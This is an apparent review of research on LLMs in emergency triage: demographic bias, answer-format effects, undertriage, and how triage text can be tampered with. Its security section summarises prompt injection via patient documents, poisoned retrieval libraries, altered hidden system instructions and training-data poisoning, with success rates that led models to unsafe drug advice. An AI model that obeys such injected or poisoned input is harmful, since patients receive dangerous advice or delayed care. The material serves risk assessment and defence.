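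Irrelevant details can make a model's triage decisions unstable or shift them in one direction. Suppose a hospital changes one such detail in each of 1,000 records. An unstable model might change the priority of 100 patients, raising 50 and lowering 50, which is a flip rate of 10%. A model with a directional shift might change only 30, a flip rate of 3%, but lower all of them.

A hospital would choose the second model if it compared only flip rates, but the first if it compared only average levels, because the first model's average hasn't changed even though 50 patients now have a less urgent level than before. A directional shift is worse in one respect because it repeatedly affects the same people, such as patients whose frequent-visitor label follows them to every visit.

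Both faults appear in *EQUITRIAGE* by Young and Matthews (2026), who built 18,714 short cases from real triage records at Beth Israel Deaconess. They added invented first names because the records carry none. In 9,346 pairs, the two versions differed only in the patient's gender and name. Five LLMs assigned an ESI level to each version.

Changing the patient's gender and name changed the triage level in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano, the lowest rate, and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, the highest. Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Nemotron-3-Super leaned slightly the other way, with a ratio of 0.92, and the other two models were close to even.

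Multiplying out the figures for two of the models shows how little the flip rate reveals about direction.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Nemotron-3-Super |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different levels | 11.7% | 43.8% |
| Woman rated less urgent | 6.7% | 21.0% |
| Man rated less urgent | 5.0% | 22.8% |
| Net shift | 1.7 points against women | 1.8 points against men |

Nemotron's flip rate is almost four times Gemini's, but their net shifts are about the same size and in opposite directions. Nemotron's main fault is that it suggests inconsistent priorities for the same illness. Under-rating a woman's urgency may still delay her care, even if the model under-rates men just as often.

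Very little of Gemini's flip rate is noise between runs. Young and Matthews put that noise at 0.4%, and removing name, age and gender brought the flip rate down to 0.5%. A hospital would need to run the same check on its own model. Running a case several times and taking the most common triage level can reduce noise, but it can't remove a model's consistent response to a name.

Removing those details reduced Gemini's agreement with the recorded levels by only 2.3%. But that is an average, and age is sometimes clinically important, for instance in someone with chest pain. Other parts of a record, such as medicines or the phrasing of a complaint, can also reveal personal characteristics. Young and Matthews cite *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) as evidence that such clues can bias triage even without the explicit labels.

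The cause differed between the two models that under-rated women. Changing only the word for gender was enough to shift DeepSeek's ratings, with a ratio of 1.57. Gemini's ratings favoured neither gender until the name was changed too. DeepSeek would still have passed a common fairness check, calibration. Young and Matthews found that men and women given the same level by DeepSeek had much the same chance of later hospital admission. Group figures like these can look fair even when a patient is rated less urgent because of her gender.

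### Race, sex and missing information

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, changed race and sex together. They used public records from the same Boston hospital and created 12 versions of each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories, for a total of 2,280 scenarios. They ran all seven LLMs at the setting that minimises random variation. They found that differences by sex were larger in some racial groups than in others. A test of sex alone would average over those groups and could miss the patients most affected.

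They treat any change in level as evidence of bias because ESI guidelines give no separate rules by sex or race, but they accept that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. For example, Patient A's sex is a reason to take her jaw pain and nausea seriously as heart symptoms. If a model raised her level because she is a woman, this test would count the change as evidence of bias. Whether the level rose or fell doesn't show whether the change was justified, so someone has to judge whether the detail is clinically relevant.

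Leaving out a detail also changes a record, and LLMs did fairly well with incomplete records. Lee and colleagues deliberately included some among 1,000 Boston test cases. They also tested models on patients from one Korean hospital after drawing examples or training data from another. On the Korean cases, agreement with experts' triage levels (kappa) was 0.599 for an LLM with a plain prompt, 0.427 for BioBERT, an older medical language model, and 0.113 for a standard machine-learning method. On the Boston cases, the plain LLM and BioBERT scored almost the same, at 0.562 and 0.572. Showing the LLM 40 similar past cases raised its score to 0.654 in Boston and 0.667 in Korea.

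That is reassuring about incomplete records in general, but less so about a particular omission. If the summary doesn't mention that the man with the cut on his head takes warfarin, a model can't take the drug into account.

### A relative's reassurance

People often arrive with someone else's opinion of their symptoms. This can cause anchoring, giving too much weight to an early or prominent piece of information. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these opinions affect ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

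The tool advises the public and does not rank patients in a waiting room. The researchers gave it four choices: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Both Patient A and a man with a sprained ankle could be sent to the emergency department, so the test provides little evidence about the order in which they would be seen there. An urgent patient who is wrongly advised to stay at home or see a doctor later may never join the queue.

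Doctors wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether a problem such as insurance or transport made it hard to get care. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians had set the correct triage level for each case, and for half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

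In those borderline cases, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without the reassuring remark and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it, a fourfold rise. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which doesn't mean that a shift was twelve times as likely. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, and the raw odds here are 32 to 208 with the remark and 8 to 232 without it, a ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

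The direction of the shifts is much less clear. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is about what chance would produce, although the abstract describes this as most of them. Eight of the 40 occurred without any reassuring remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 that occurred with one were towards less urgent care. Thirty of the 32 also stayed within the levels that the physicians had accepted.

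The relative's reassuring remark also didn't increase undertriage in clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner. The rate was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that a relative's reassurance makes ChatGPT Health's urgency ratings less stable in borderline cases, but they don't show that it consistently lowers them.

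Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. The difference in undertriage between Black and White patients could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 higher.

### How the form of the answer changes the error rate

The study drew most attention for finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged patients in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%). It sent them to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the physicians wanted them in an emergency department at once. Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such error in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

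ChatGPT Health's explanations are the most useful evidence for a case like Patient B's. In the asthma case, it noted slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that all five errors in ketoacidosis occurred when the case included laboratory results. Some of the explanations called normal potassium and creatinine results reassuring. The numbers are small, but normal results may have had much the same effect as a reassuring relative, which could matter for Patient A, whose vital signs are all normal.

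Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52% comes from how the test was set up. The original prompt told the tool to choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers ran the same cases, without the added changes, through six other models in four formats. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

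| How the researchers put the case | How the model answered | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 20.8% |

Every free-text answer below the emergency level fell in the 24-to-48-hour group, although many advised the patient to be seen the same day, or to go to the emergency department if a blood test at home came back high. Two LLMs had to assign that advice to one of four letters. The last two rows use the same patient message, so changing the form of the answer changed the rate by 29 percentage points, far more than the reassuring remark changed ChatGPT Health's advice.

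Asking a model to answer with a letter doesn't always produce the better result. In a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 25 in free text to none with letters. Both Claude models recommended emergency care all 25 times in both formats. A triage product that outputs a number could therefore behave differently from the chatbot a nurse tried at home.

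In their critique, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, and they concede that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They also dispute the standard, because the clinician who audited their results did not think the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay such a patient. If asthma is excluded, 5 of ChatGPT Health's 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%) undertriaged the patient. That is far below 52%, but still worrying for a condition that can kill.

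Newer models still make triage errors on questions about breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11.

### When changes lead to more care

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant wording tended to raise patients' priority rather than lower it. They took clinical cases from four existing collections and changed the patient's gender, removed it, or rewrote the description in a colourful or uncertain tone. Five LLMs answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether they could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. Ten physicians judged a sample of the same material, and no physician saw two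 versions of one case.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Changing the text often made this worse and also reduced the models' accuracy. GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the patient described the problem in a colourful tone.

To check whether the rewriting had changed the medical meaning, Gourabathina and colleagues looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points on average, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. MedGemma-27B's fell by only 1.3, though it had been the least accurate to begin with. Contrary to the trend towards more care, some changes led Qwen to give harmful advice more often on whether a patient could manage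 at home.

Gourabathina and colleagues' results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues partly because the two studies score answers differently. Huang and colleagues gave 100 points to the most comprehensive treatment, so a model that ordered both a scan and a surgical referral for knee pain got full marks. Gourabathina and colleagues would count the same answer as an error if the physicians thought the patient needed neither. A shift towards less care therefore lowers a model's score in Huang and colleagues' study, but may count as an improvement under Gourabathina and colleagues' scoring.

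Results also depend on the task. In the UT Southwestern study, one patient in each pair had to come second, whereas in a yes-or-no test the model can recommend an appointment for every patient. A model could therefore lean towards more care in a yes-or-no test and still put the wrong patient first when it has to rank two. "See someone in person" also covers everything from a clinic to an emergency department, so the answer can't show a drop in priority from level 2 to level 3.

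The studies also differ in the kind of wording they tested. A patient who describes pain vividly may make an illness sound worse, whereas a clinician who writes that the patient "claims" to be in pain makes it sound doubtful. The first might well raise priority and the second lower it. This explanation is fairly plausible, but it remains a guess because none of these studies tried both kinds of wording on the same model and task.

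UT Southwestern reported a null result for race, whereas Lee and colleagues found differences. Differences in the models and in the question asked are more likely causes than a difference between hospitals, because both studies used records from Beth Israel Deaconess. Several of the models in Lee's study were older. The question matters because a small change in the assessment of a patient may cross the line between two ESI levels without changing who comes first in a pair. The gender results don't conflict in the same way, because sex is not among the details for which Alexander reports a null result.

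The evidence is also mixed on whether making a model reason before it answers helps. In Young and Matthews' test, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with the recorded levels and raised the flip rate in four of them. Lee and colleagues saw agreement on the Boston records fall from 0.562 to 0.386 with a similar prompt. Benning and colleagues, however, got their best result with a stepwise prompt. The most likely reason is that their prompt took the model through the triage procedure in order, while general instructions to reason leave it free to arrive at a different level. More reasoning partly reduced the effect of stigmatising language, but the outcome measured there was treatment, not triage level.

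An upward shift can also cause harm. If anxious or colourful descriptions raise other patients to level 2 in a full department, Patient A, who calmly mentions an ache in her jaw, may wait longer.

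## Where generated triage text could be tampered with

In the studies so far, researchers altered copies of records to see how a model would respond. In a working department, someone could tamper with a patient's record in the same way, or with other parts of the system. The triage level an LLM suggests for Patient A depends on what she says, any documents the software reads, the hospital's written instructions to the model, and the model itself. Unlike an edit to her note, an edit to the instructions affects every patient who arrives afterwards.

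The table lists six places where the triage text or the system's behaviour can change. Who has access to these places differs between hospitals, and most traces of a change exist only if the hospital or vendor has chosen to keep them.

| Where the change happens | Who has access | Patients exposed | What trace remains | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's words and outside documents | The patient, companions, and whoever wrote or forwarded a document | Usually one | The recording or the original document | The triage nurse, who can see the patient |
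| Reference library | Staff who maintain it, the vendor, and publishers of any outside source | Everyone whose case calls up the altered page | The library's edit history and a log of retrieved passages | A clinician who knows the guideline |
| Training data | People who enter, label or prepare records at the hospital, a partner or the vendor | Everyone the model assesses, or only patients with a certain feature | The training set, if the developer still has it | An analyst who compares outcomes between groups, probably months later |
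| Hospital's instructions to the model | IT staff, the vendor's support team, sometimes a clinical lead | Everyone from the moment of the edit | The old version and a record of who changed it | A second person who approves edits, or nurses who see a run of odd levels |
| Model version | The vendor, or the company that hosts the model | Everyone, at every hospital on that version | A version number stored with each output | Whoever tracks how many patients get each level |
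| Output on its way to the record | Staff who maintain the connecting software, or anyone who controls the nurse's computer | One patient, or all whose results use that connection | A mismatch between the model's log and the record | The nurse, if the level on screen differs from the level filed |

The changes that put the most patients at risk tend to be the hardest to see from the triage desk. A nurse who has just spoken to Patient A may notice that the patient's note is wrong, but nobody in the room can inspect the data a vendor used to train the model.

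### Text that a patient brings

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. It works because an LLM receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's information together as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, if the software reads a letter that Patient B brought from another clinic, and the letter contains an instruction meant for the software, the model may follow it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* explains that images and a file's hidden data can also carry instructions, so the nurse may not see the instruction even after reading the letter.

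Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested prompt injection on treatment advice. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, and used them to run 216 six-turn conversations between a patient and an LLM. In 108 of these, a program altered the patient's third message before the model received it, either to steer the model towards an unsuitable treatment or to cite invented research in favour of one. The other 108 were controls.

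The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94.4%) and in four of the controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it in every altered conversation. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36, and it refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Two turns later, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 altered conversations. Asan Medical Center's press release about the study, *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), puts this rate above 80% for all three models, but the paper gives 38.9% for Claude 3 Haiku.

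Those three are small, inexpensive models. The researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger ones, using five altered conversations for each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. These fifteen conversations about one drug show that the larger models were vulnerable, but they are too few to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

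The 94.4% figure also depends on the attacker already being able to rewrite the patient's messages. For the larger models, the researchers simulated malicious code running in the patient's browser. The paper says that prompt injection needs no privileged access, which is true when someone does it through their own words or a letter they bring. But to alter another patient's conversation in the way tested here, an attacker would first need control of that patient's browser or of software connected to it.

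None of the models had to assign a priority, and no clinician checked the advice. A nurse who can see Patient B struggling to breathe has good reason to reject a suggestion of level 4, but would have much less evidence for rejecting the same suggestion for Patient A.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) comes closer to triage, at least by subject. Its 9,697 items are built from medical exam questions and questions about published research. In 644 of them the attack is in the user's question, and 600 of those are labelled "emergency triage". But the label covers any question about an immediate threat to life or an urgent action. One published example is a question about the next step in treating a man who appears to have been poisoned. A harmful answer there means bad emergency advice, which is not the same error as placing a patient at level 3 instead of level 2.

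The researchers used another LLM to judge the harm in each response on a scale from 0 to 4, and counted 3 or above as severe. On the 67 test items with the attack in the question, the rate of severe harm ranged from 64.2% to 98.5% across the 13 main models. GPT-5.5, which they added later as a limited check, had a rate of 62.7%.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring. The researchers counted a response as unsafe if the judge's verdict was unreadable, a cautious choice that can greatly inflate a score. The 98.5% rate was for Meditron-7B, a medical model. The paper's other results imply that the judge found severe harm in only 7 of Meditron's 67 responses and gave no readable verdict on 59, compared with 34 and 10 for Qwen-2.5-72B. When two other LLMs judged Qwen's responses, neither found severe harm in any of them.

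Two physicians who scored 300 responses agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was severe. This suggests the scale is usable, but as Lee, Jang and Choi acknowledge, it doesn't validate the automated judge. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that injected text can alter emergency advice, but a hospital shouldn't use its percentages to estimate risk.

### The reference library

Retrieval reduced overtriage in Wong and Wong's Hong Kong test, but it also lets anyone who can edit the library of guidelines and past cases influence the suggested triage level. One altered page on chest pain could affect every patient like Patient A until someone corrects it. The system may also retrieve a past case that was triaged wrongly and give it to the model as an example to follow.

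MPIB also includes 582 items in which the attack is in a retrieved document. Severe harm was less common here, at 1.6% to 64.1% across the 13 models on 64 test items. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced none, but the judge rated 40.6% of GPT-5.5's responses and 54.7% of Gemini's as at least moderately harmful, meaning they could mislead someone. Even a moderate error might matter at the triage desk, where a slightly reassuring phrase could move a patient from level 2 to level 3.

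None of these 582 items was about emergency triage. In each one, the researchers also gave the altered document directly to the model, so the results don't account for the chance that the software would never retrieve it. In a separate check, three retrieval programs consistently ranked the altered document in their top three, but they were choosing from only ten documents, and a hospital's library would be much larger.

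### The hospital's instructions

A hospital or vendor writes standing instructions that the model receives with every patient. These may be short. The basic version in Young and Matthews' gender test used three sentences to tell the model to act as a triage nurse, assign an ESI level and briefly justify it. Anyone with permission to edit these instructions can change how the system triages without writing code.

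*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how tampering with instructions that users can't see affects the models' advice about vaccination, medicines and diagnostic tests. The study used summaries of 200 discharge notes from patients who had been in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records appear in several of the studies above.

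| Advice given | GPT-4, normal | GPT-4, altered | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine recommended | 100.0% | 4.0% | 88.1% | 6.5% |
| Dangerous drug combination recommended | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 61.2% |
| MRI scan recommended | 24.9% | 88.6% | 29.9% | 93.5% |

In one sense the models were working as intended, because a hospital wants its model to follow the hospital's instructions. Following instructions more faithfully would not make a model safer here, so the main protection is controlling who can edit the instructions. Yang and colleagues recommend making all such instructions visible to users, which would help a triage department only if someone there read them.

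The attack had only limited success in changing GPT-4's vaccine advice on a second set of patient summaries, taken from published case reports. The researchers think this was because those reports often describe how the patient's illness turned out, which left less room to suggest complications. A triage note contains no outcome, so the attack may work better there, but the researchers didn't test any triage notes.

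This experiment is the most relevant to a hospital triage system, because such a system would also have instructions that nurses don't normally see. However, like the other security studies, it doesn't measure ESI levels; its outcome is treatment advice. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* compares the ESI levels GPT-4o-mini gave the same visit with no added detail, with a favourable one and with an unfavourable one. The same comparison would work for altered instructions.

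### Training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later makes mistakes. The hospital may have no altered text to find, because the fault is in the model. The model could still suggest level 3 for Patient A even if the note was accurate and the instructions were unchanged.

Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They used notes from 1,000 patients, paired with either normal or harmful answers. The model trained on harmful answers recommended the dangerous drug combination for 60.2% of the test patients, compared with 0.5% for the model trained on normal ones. The two models scored almost the same on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, at 80.2% and 80.8%, so a hospital that checked only the exam score would have no reason to suspect the first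 model.

Other ways of detecting poisoning were also unreliable. The poisoned models tended to have larger weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but this is hard to interpret without a clean copy to compare them with, and vendors of commercial models rarely give customers access to the weights. Rewording the input reduced harmful answers from GPT-4o, but the reduction was much smaller once the researchers had included reworded examples in the poisoned training data.

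Studies disagree on how much training data an attacker would have to corrupt. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) concludes from 41 security studies that 100 to 500 samples are enough, however large the training set. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the effect grew with the share of harmful training examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about three-quarters.

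The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Abtahi's success rates apply to inputs with a trigger, a feature that sets off the bad behaviour, while Yang and colleagues changed the advice for patients in general. A narrow change plausibly takes fewer examples. It would also be harder to spot in triage, because the department's average wait could look normal while one group of patients waited longer. However, much of the evidence behind Abtahi's figure comes from laboratory tests on general text and images, and the language models had at most 13 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than the largest models now in use.

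Abtahi applies these findings to eight invented scenarios. In the one closest to triage, someone alters 300 to 500 old records so that a model allocating intensive care beds and ventilators in a crisis gives certain groups lower priority. Abtahi estimates that detection would take more than a year, but gives the scenario a low confidence rating and calls its context speculative. The scenario also differs from routine emergency triage because it involves rationing treatment in a disaster.

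The estimates of exposure are more useful for planning. In another scenario, a poisoned model from one vendor reaches 50 to 200 institutions, so even a hospital that never trains a model on its own records depends on how well its vendor protected the training data. Abtahi argues that building a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, because staff with routine access to records could corrupt the data, and in-house models usually start from someone else's model. The detection times, from months to years, are expert judgements, not measurements from hospitals.

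### Between the model and the record

Some systems generate text that neither the patient nor the nurse normally sees. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) tests designs in which a model first condenses the triage note into a short case description or sorts it into fields such as chief complaint and vital signs. The model then uses that text to predict the ESI level. If the condensed version leaves out Patient B's oxygen saturation, he may be rated less urgent even though the nurse's note is correct. A reviewer who had only the note and the final level would struggle to see why.

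Connecting software then carries the suggested level to the patient's record. Someone who controls that software or the nurse's computer could change the level without tricking the model. The simulated browser code in Lee, Jun and colleagues' study changed messages on their way to the model, but code in the same position could change the answer on its way back. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent this. None of the four security studies measured this kind of tampering, probably because it is an ordinary computer security problem that hospitals already have with laboratory results and prescriptions.

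### Accidents with the same effect

The same thing can happen without anyone intending harm. A vendor might replace the model without telling its customers, or a manager might shorten the note template and lose the line that recorded Patient A's sweating.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, switching models changed X-ray advice almost as much as an attack did. With the same notes and the same normal instructions, untampered GPT-4 recommended an X-ray for 32.3% of patients and untampered GPT-4o for 60.2%. The attack raised GPT-4's rate to 63.2%. The two versions were dated only about five weeks apart. An update won't always have such a large effect, and more X-rays may even have been right for these patients. But a hospital that guards against attackers and doesn't check updates could miss a change this large.

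Well-meant retraining can also greatly change a model's advice. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 8.0% of patients before fine-tuning on normal answers and for 86.6% afterwards. The researchers wanted the model's advice to shift that way, but a hospital that retrained a model to write better notes could unintentionally change the triage levels the model assigns.

Edits to the instructions can backfire too. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made most of the models in Young and Matthews' test less stable, but somebody could easily add that request to make the system more careful.

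Some changes would be hard to call either malicious or accidental. In a full department, the pressure to downgrade patients could lead a manager to edit the system's instructions so that fewer patients come out at level 2. The manager might see this as correcting an over-cautious system, and may even be right that it overtriages. But the edit would apply to every patient, including Patient A, whereas a nurse who gives in to the pressure downgrades one patient at a time.

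The patient waits just as long whether the change was accidental or deliberate, but the hospital should respond to an accident by controlling updates better and to a deliberate change by investigating it. The triage note alone will rarely show which it was, so the hospital needs records of who changed what, and when.

### How likely deliberate tampering is

None of the four security studies reports a confirmed case of someone altering triage text in a working hospital. The three sets of experiments used simulated conversations, exam and research questions, or stored patient records, and Abtahi states that the eight scenarios are not documented incidents. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such tampering hasn't happened, because none of the studies surveyed hospital incidents. A department that doesn't keep the original text might also be unable to confirm that someone had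 altered it.

Data poisoning has been shown to work in a laboratory, but whether anyone will try it in a hospital depends on motive, access and whether there is an easier way to get the same result. The evidence therefore doesn't support Abtahi's claim that data poisoning in clinical AI is inevitable.

An attempt to harm one particular patient through an LLM seems unlikely. The attacker would have to know when the patient was coming, get the altered text into the right place, and rely on the nurse accepting the suggestion. Even then, the result might be only a longer wait. An insider with enough access to alter the text could often change the patient's triage level in the record directly. Criminals who want money can already get it more dependably by locking a hospital's computers and demanding payment.

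Abtahi lists other possible motives, including sabotage, commercial advantage and hostility towards a particular group. These fit changes to training data or instructions better, because one edit can affect many people. Staff who enter or prepare records may already have the necessary access, but they would need to know that their records will end up in a training set, and any effect might take months. One scenario, which Abtahi also rates as low-confidence, needs 200 to 500 people to attend appointments with invented histories over 12 to 18 months, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000. A company or government could easily afford this but would struggle to keep hundreds of participants quiet for that long.

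A much more ordinary motive for tampering is wanting to be seen sooner. Patients can already exaggerate their symptoms to a nurse, and some may learn which wording makes the software rate them as more urgent. They need no special access to do this and may not think of it as an attack. If it works, Patient A drops back in the queue even though nobody has altered her record. None of the four security studies measured this harm to other waiting patients. Three tested for unsafe or misleading medical answers, and Abtahi ran no experiments.

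Nobody has counted how often any of these happen, so this ranking is a judgement. Unplanned effects of updates and edited instructions look the most likely, because vendors and hospitals change software routinely and can introduce errors unintentionally. Patients trying to raise their own priority probably come next, at least where the software reads their words directly. A deliberate change by an insider is less likely but could affect far more people, and a poisoned commercial model looks the least likely but potentially the most widespread. A hospital with limited time has good reason to start with its own instructions and the model version, because both are likely to change and affect many patients. It can keep its own record of the instructions and require its vendor to report the model version.

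## What a wrong triage note looks like and why staff miss it

Staff see only the finished triage note, whether a faulty update or a hostile insider altered it, and they usually have a minute or two to judge it. A few changed words can lower Patient A's and Patient B's priority without making their notes look odd.

### Two notes, before and after

| | True note | Altered note |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 61-year-old woman, diabetes. Jaw ache, nausea and sweating for 40 minutes. Vital signs normal. | 61-year-old woman, diabetes. Jaw ache and nausea for several days. Vital signs normal. |
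| Patient B | 34-year-old man, asthma. Short of breath, speaking in short phrases. Respiratory rate 28, oxygen saturation 91%. | 34-year-old man, asthma. Short of breath, speaking in full sentences. Respiratory rate 18, oxygen saturation 91%. |

Patient A's altered note leaves out "sweating" and says her symptoms have lasted several days instead of 40 minutes. A nurse with the correct note should consider a heart attack at decision point B, because the symptoms came on suddenly in a 61-year-old with diabetes. Jaw ache that has lasted for days looks more like a bad tooth, and painkillers on an empty stomach would explain the nausea. If the nurse still wants an electrocardiogram and blood tests, Patient A is level 3. A nurse who assumes the problem is dental may expect her to need only an examination and some tablets, which makes her level 5. As before, her vital signs are normal, so the nurse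 can't tell from them that she is an urgent case.

In the altered note, Patient B's respiratory rate is normal and he seems to be talking comfortably. He could be a man with mild asthma who has run out of his inhaler. He would be level 3 if he needed a nebuliser and a chest X-ray, and level 4 if he needed only a nebuliser. The one remaining clue is his oxygen saturation, which is still 91%, just below the limit at decision point D, so the nurse has to reconsider. But because his respiratory rate looks normal, the nurse could blame the 91% on a cold finger or a loose probe. If the alteration had also changed 91% to 97%, the note would no longer contain that clue.

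Neither altered note contains a contradiction or an impossible value. Many people arrive with exactly these complaints, and level 3 or lower is right for many of them. The nurse who took Patient A's history may remember the 40 minutes, but a colleague who takes over the waiting room at a shift change never heard about them.

### Which errors show in the text

| Error | Example | Visible in the text alone? | What would reveal it |
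|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Patient A's sweating is missing | No | The recording, or the patient |
| Fabrication | A heart scan that never took place | Only if another line contradicts it | The recording or the older record |
| Reversed negation | "No chest pain" for a patient who reported it | Only if another line contradicts it | The recording, or the patient |
| Wrong time course | "Several days" for 40 minutes | Rarely | The recording, or the patient |
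| Wrong number | A respiratory rate of 18 for 28 | Only if the value is implausible | The monitor, or a new measurement |
| False reassurance | "Speaking in full sentences" | Sometimes, if the facts beside it don't fit | A look at the patient |
| Correct note, mismatched level | Patient B's true note with level 4 | Yes | The triage scale |

These categories overlap. "Speaking in full sentences" is both a fabrication and a false reassurance. Beside a respiratory rate of 28, it might make a nurse suspicious, but in Patient B's altered note the rate has changed too, so each error makes the other more believable.

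A triage level that doesn't match the note is the only error in the table that a reader can always detect from the screen alone, provided they know the scale and take the time to compare the two.

Researchers have found several of these errors in text that nobody tampered with. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies and a 145 mg strength as 160 mg. One GPT-4 summary in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) gave a positive result for an eye-movement test that was negative, and another left out a concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol (paracetamol).

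Checking a note against its source does not always reveal an error, because the source can be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other carried 12. Of the 10 errors in what the patient had said, the first scribe repeated 8 and the second repeated all 10. If an interpreter fails to mention Patient A's sweating, the note will omit it too and still match the interpreter's English.

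A recording also leaves out whatever nobody said aloud. *Beyond human ears* points out that scribes working from audio can't capture body language or visible distress. If a patient is grey or leaning forward to breathe, the draft won't include it unless somebody mentions it.

### How often drafted notes are wrong

Three studies give usable error rates, but none covers notes drafted at a triage desk. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote under 18 different set-ups on 25 mock primary care consultations. Williams and colleagues had emergency medicine residents check summaries of 100 real visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked clinic doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate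 an ambient scribe's drafts of their own visits.

| Study | Text checked | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 GPT-4 notes | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 GPT-4 summaries | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 scribe drafts | 11.5% of notes | 18.0% of notes |

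The first row looks far better than the second mainly because its figure is per sentence. Asgari and colleagues found 191 unsupported sentences in 450 notes, or about four for every ten notes. Omissions averaged nearly four per note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A vendor can truthfully quote a rate near the bottom of that range for a product that makes errors in a third of its notes.

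Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They classed 44% of the unsupported sentences as major, compared with 17% of the omissions, and concluded that unsupported statements are more likely to cause harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major unsupported sentences. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, which is most of what a triage note contains. About 30% of the unsupported sentences were reversed negations.

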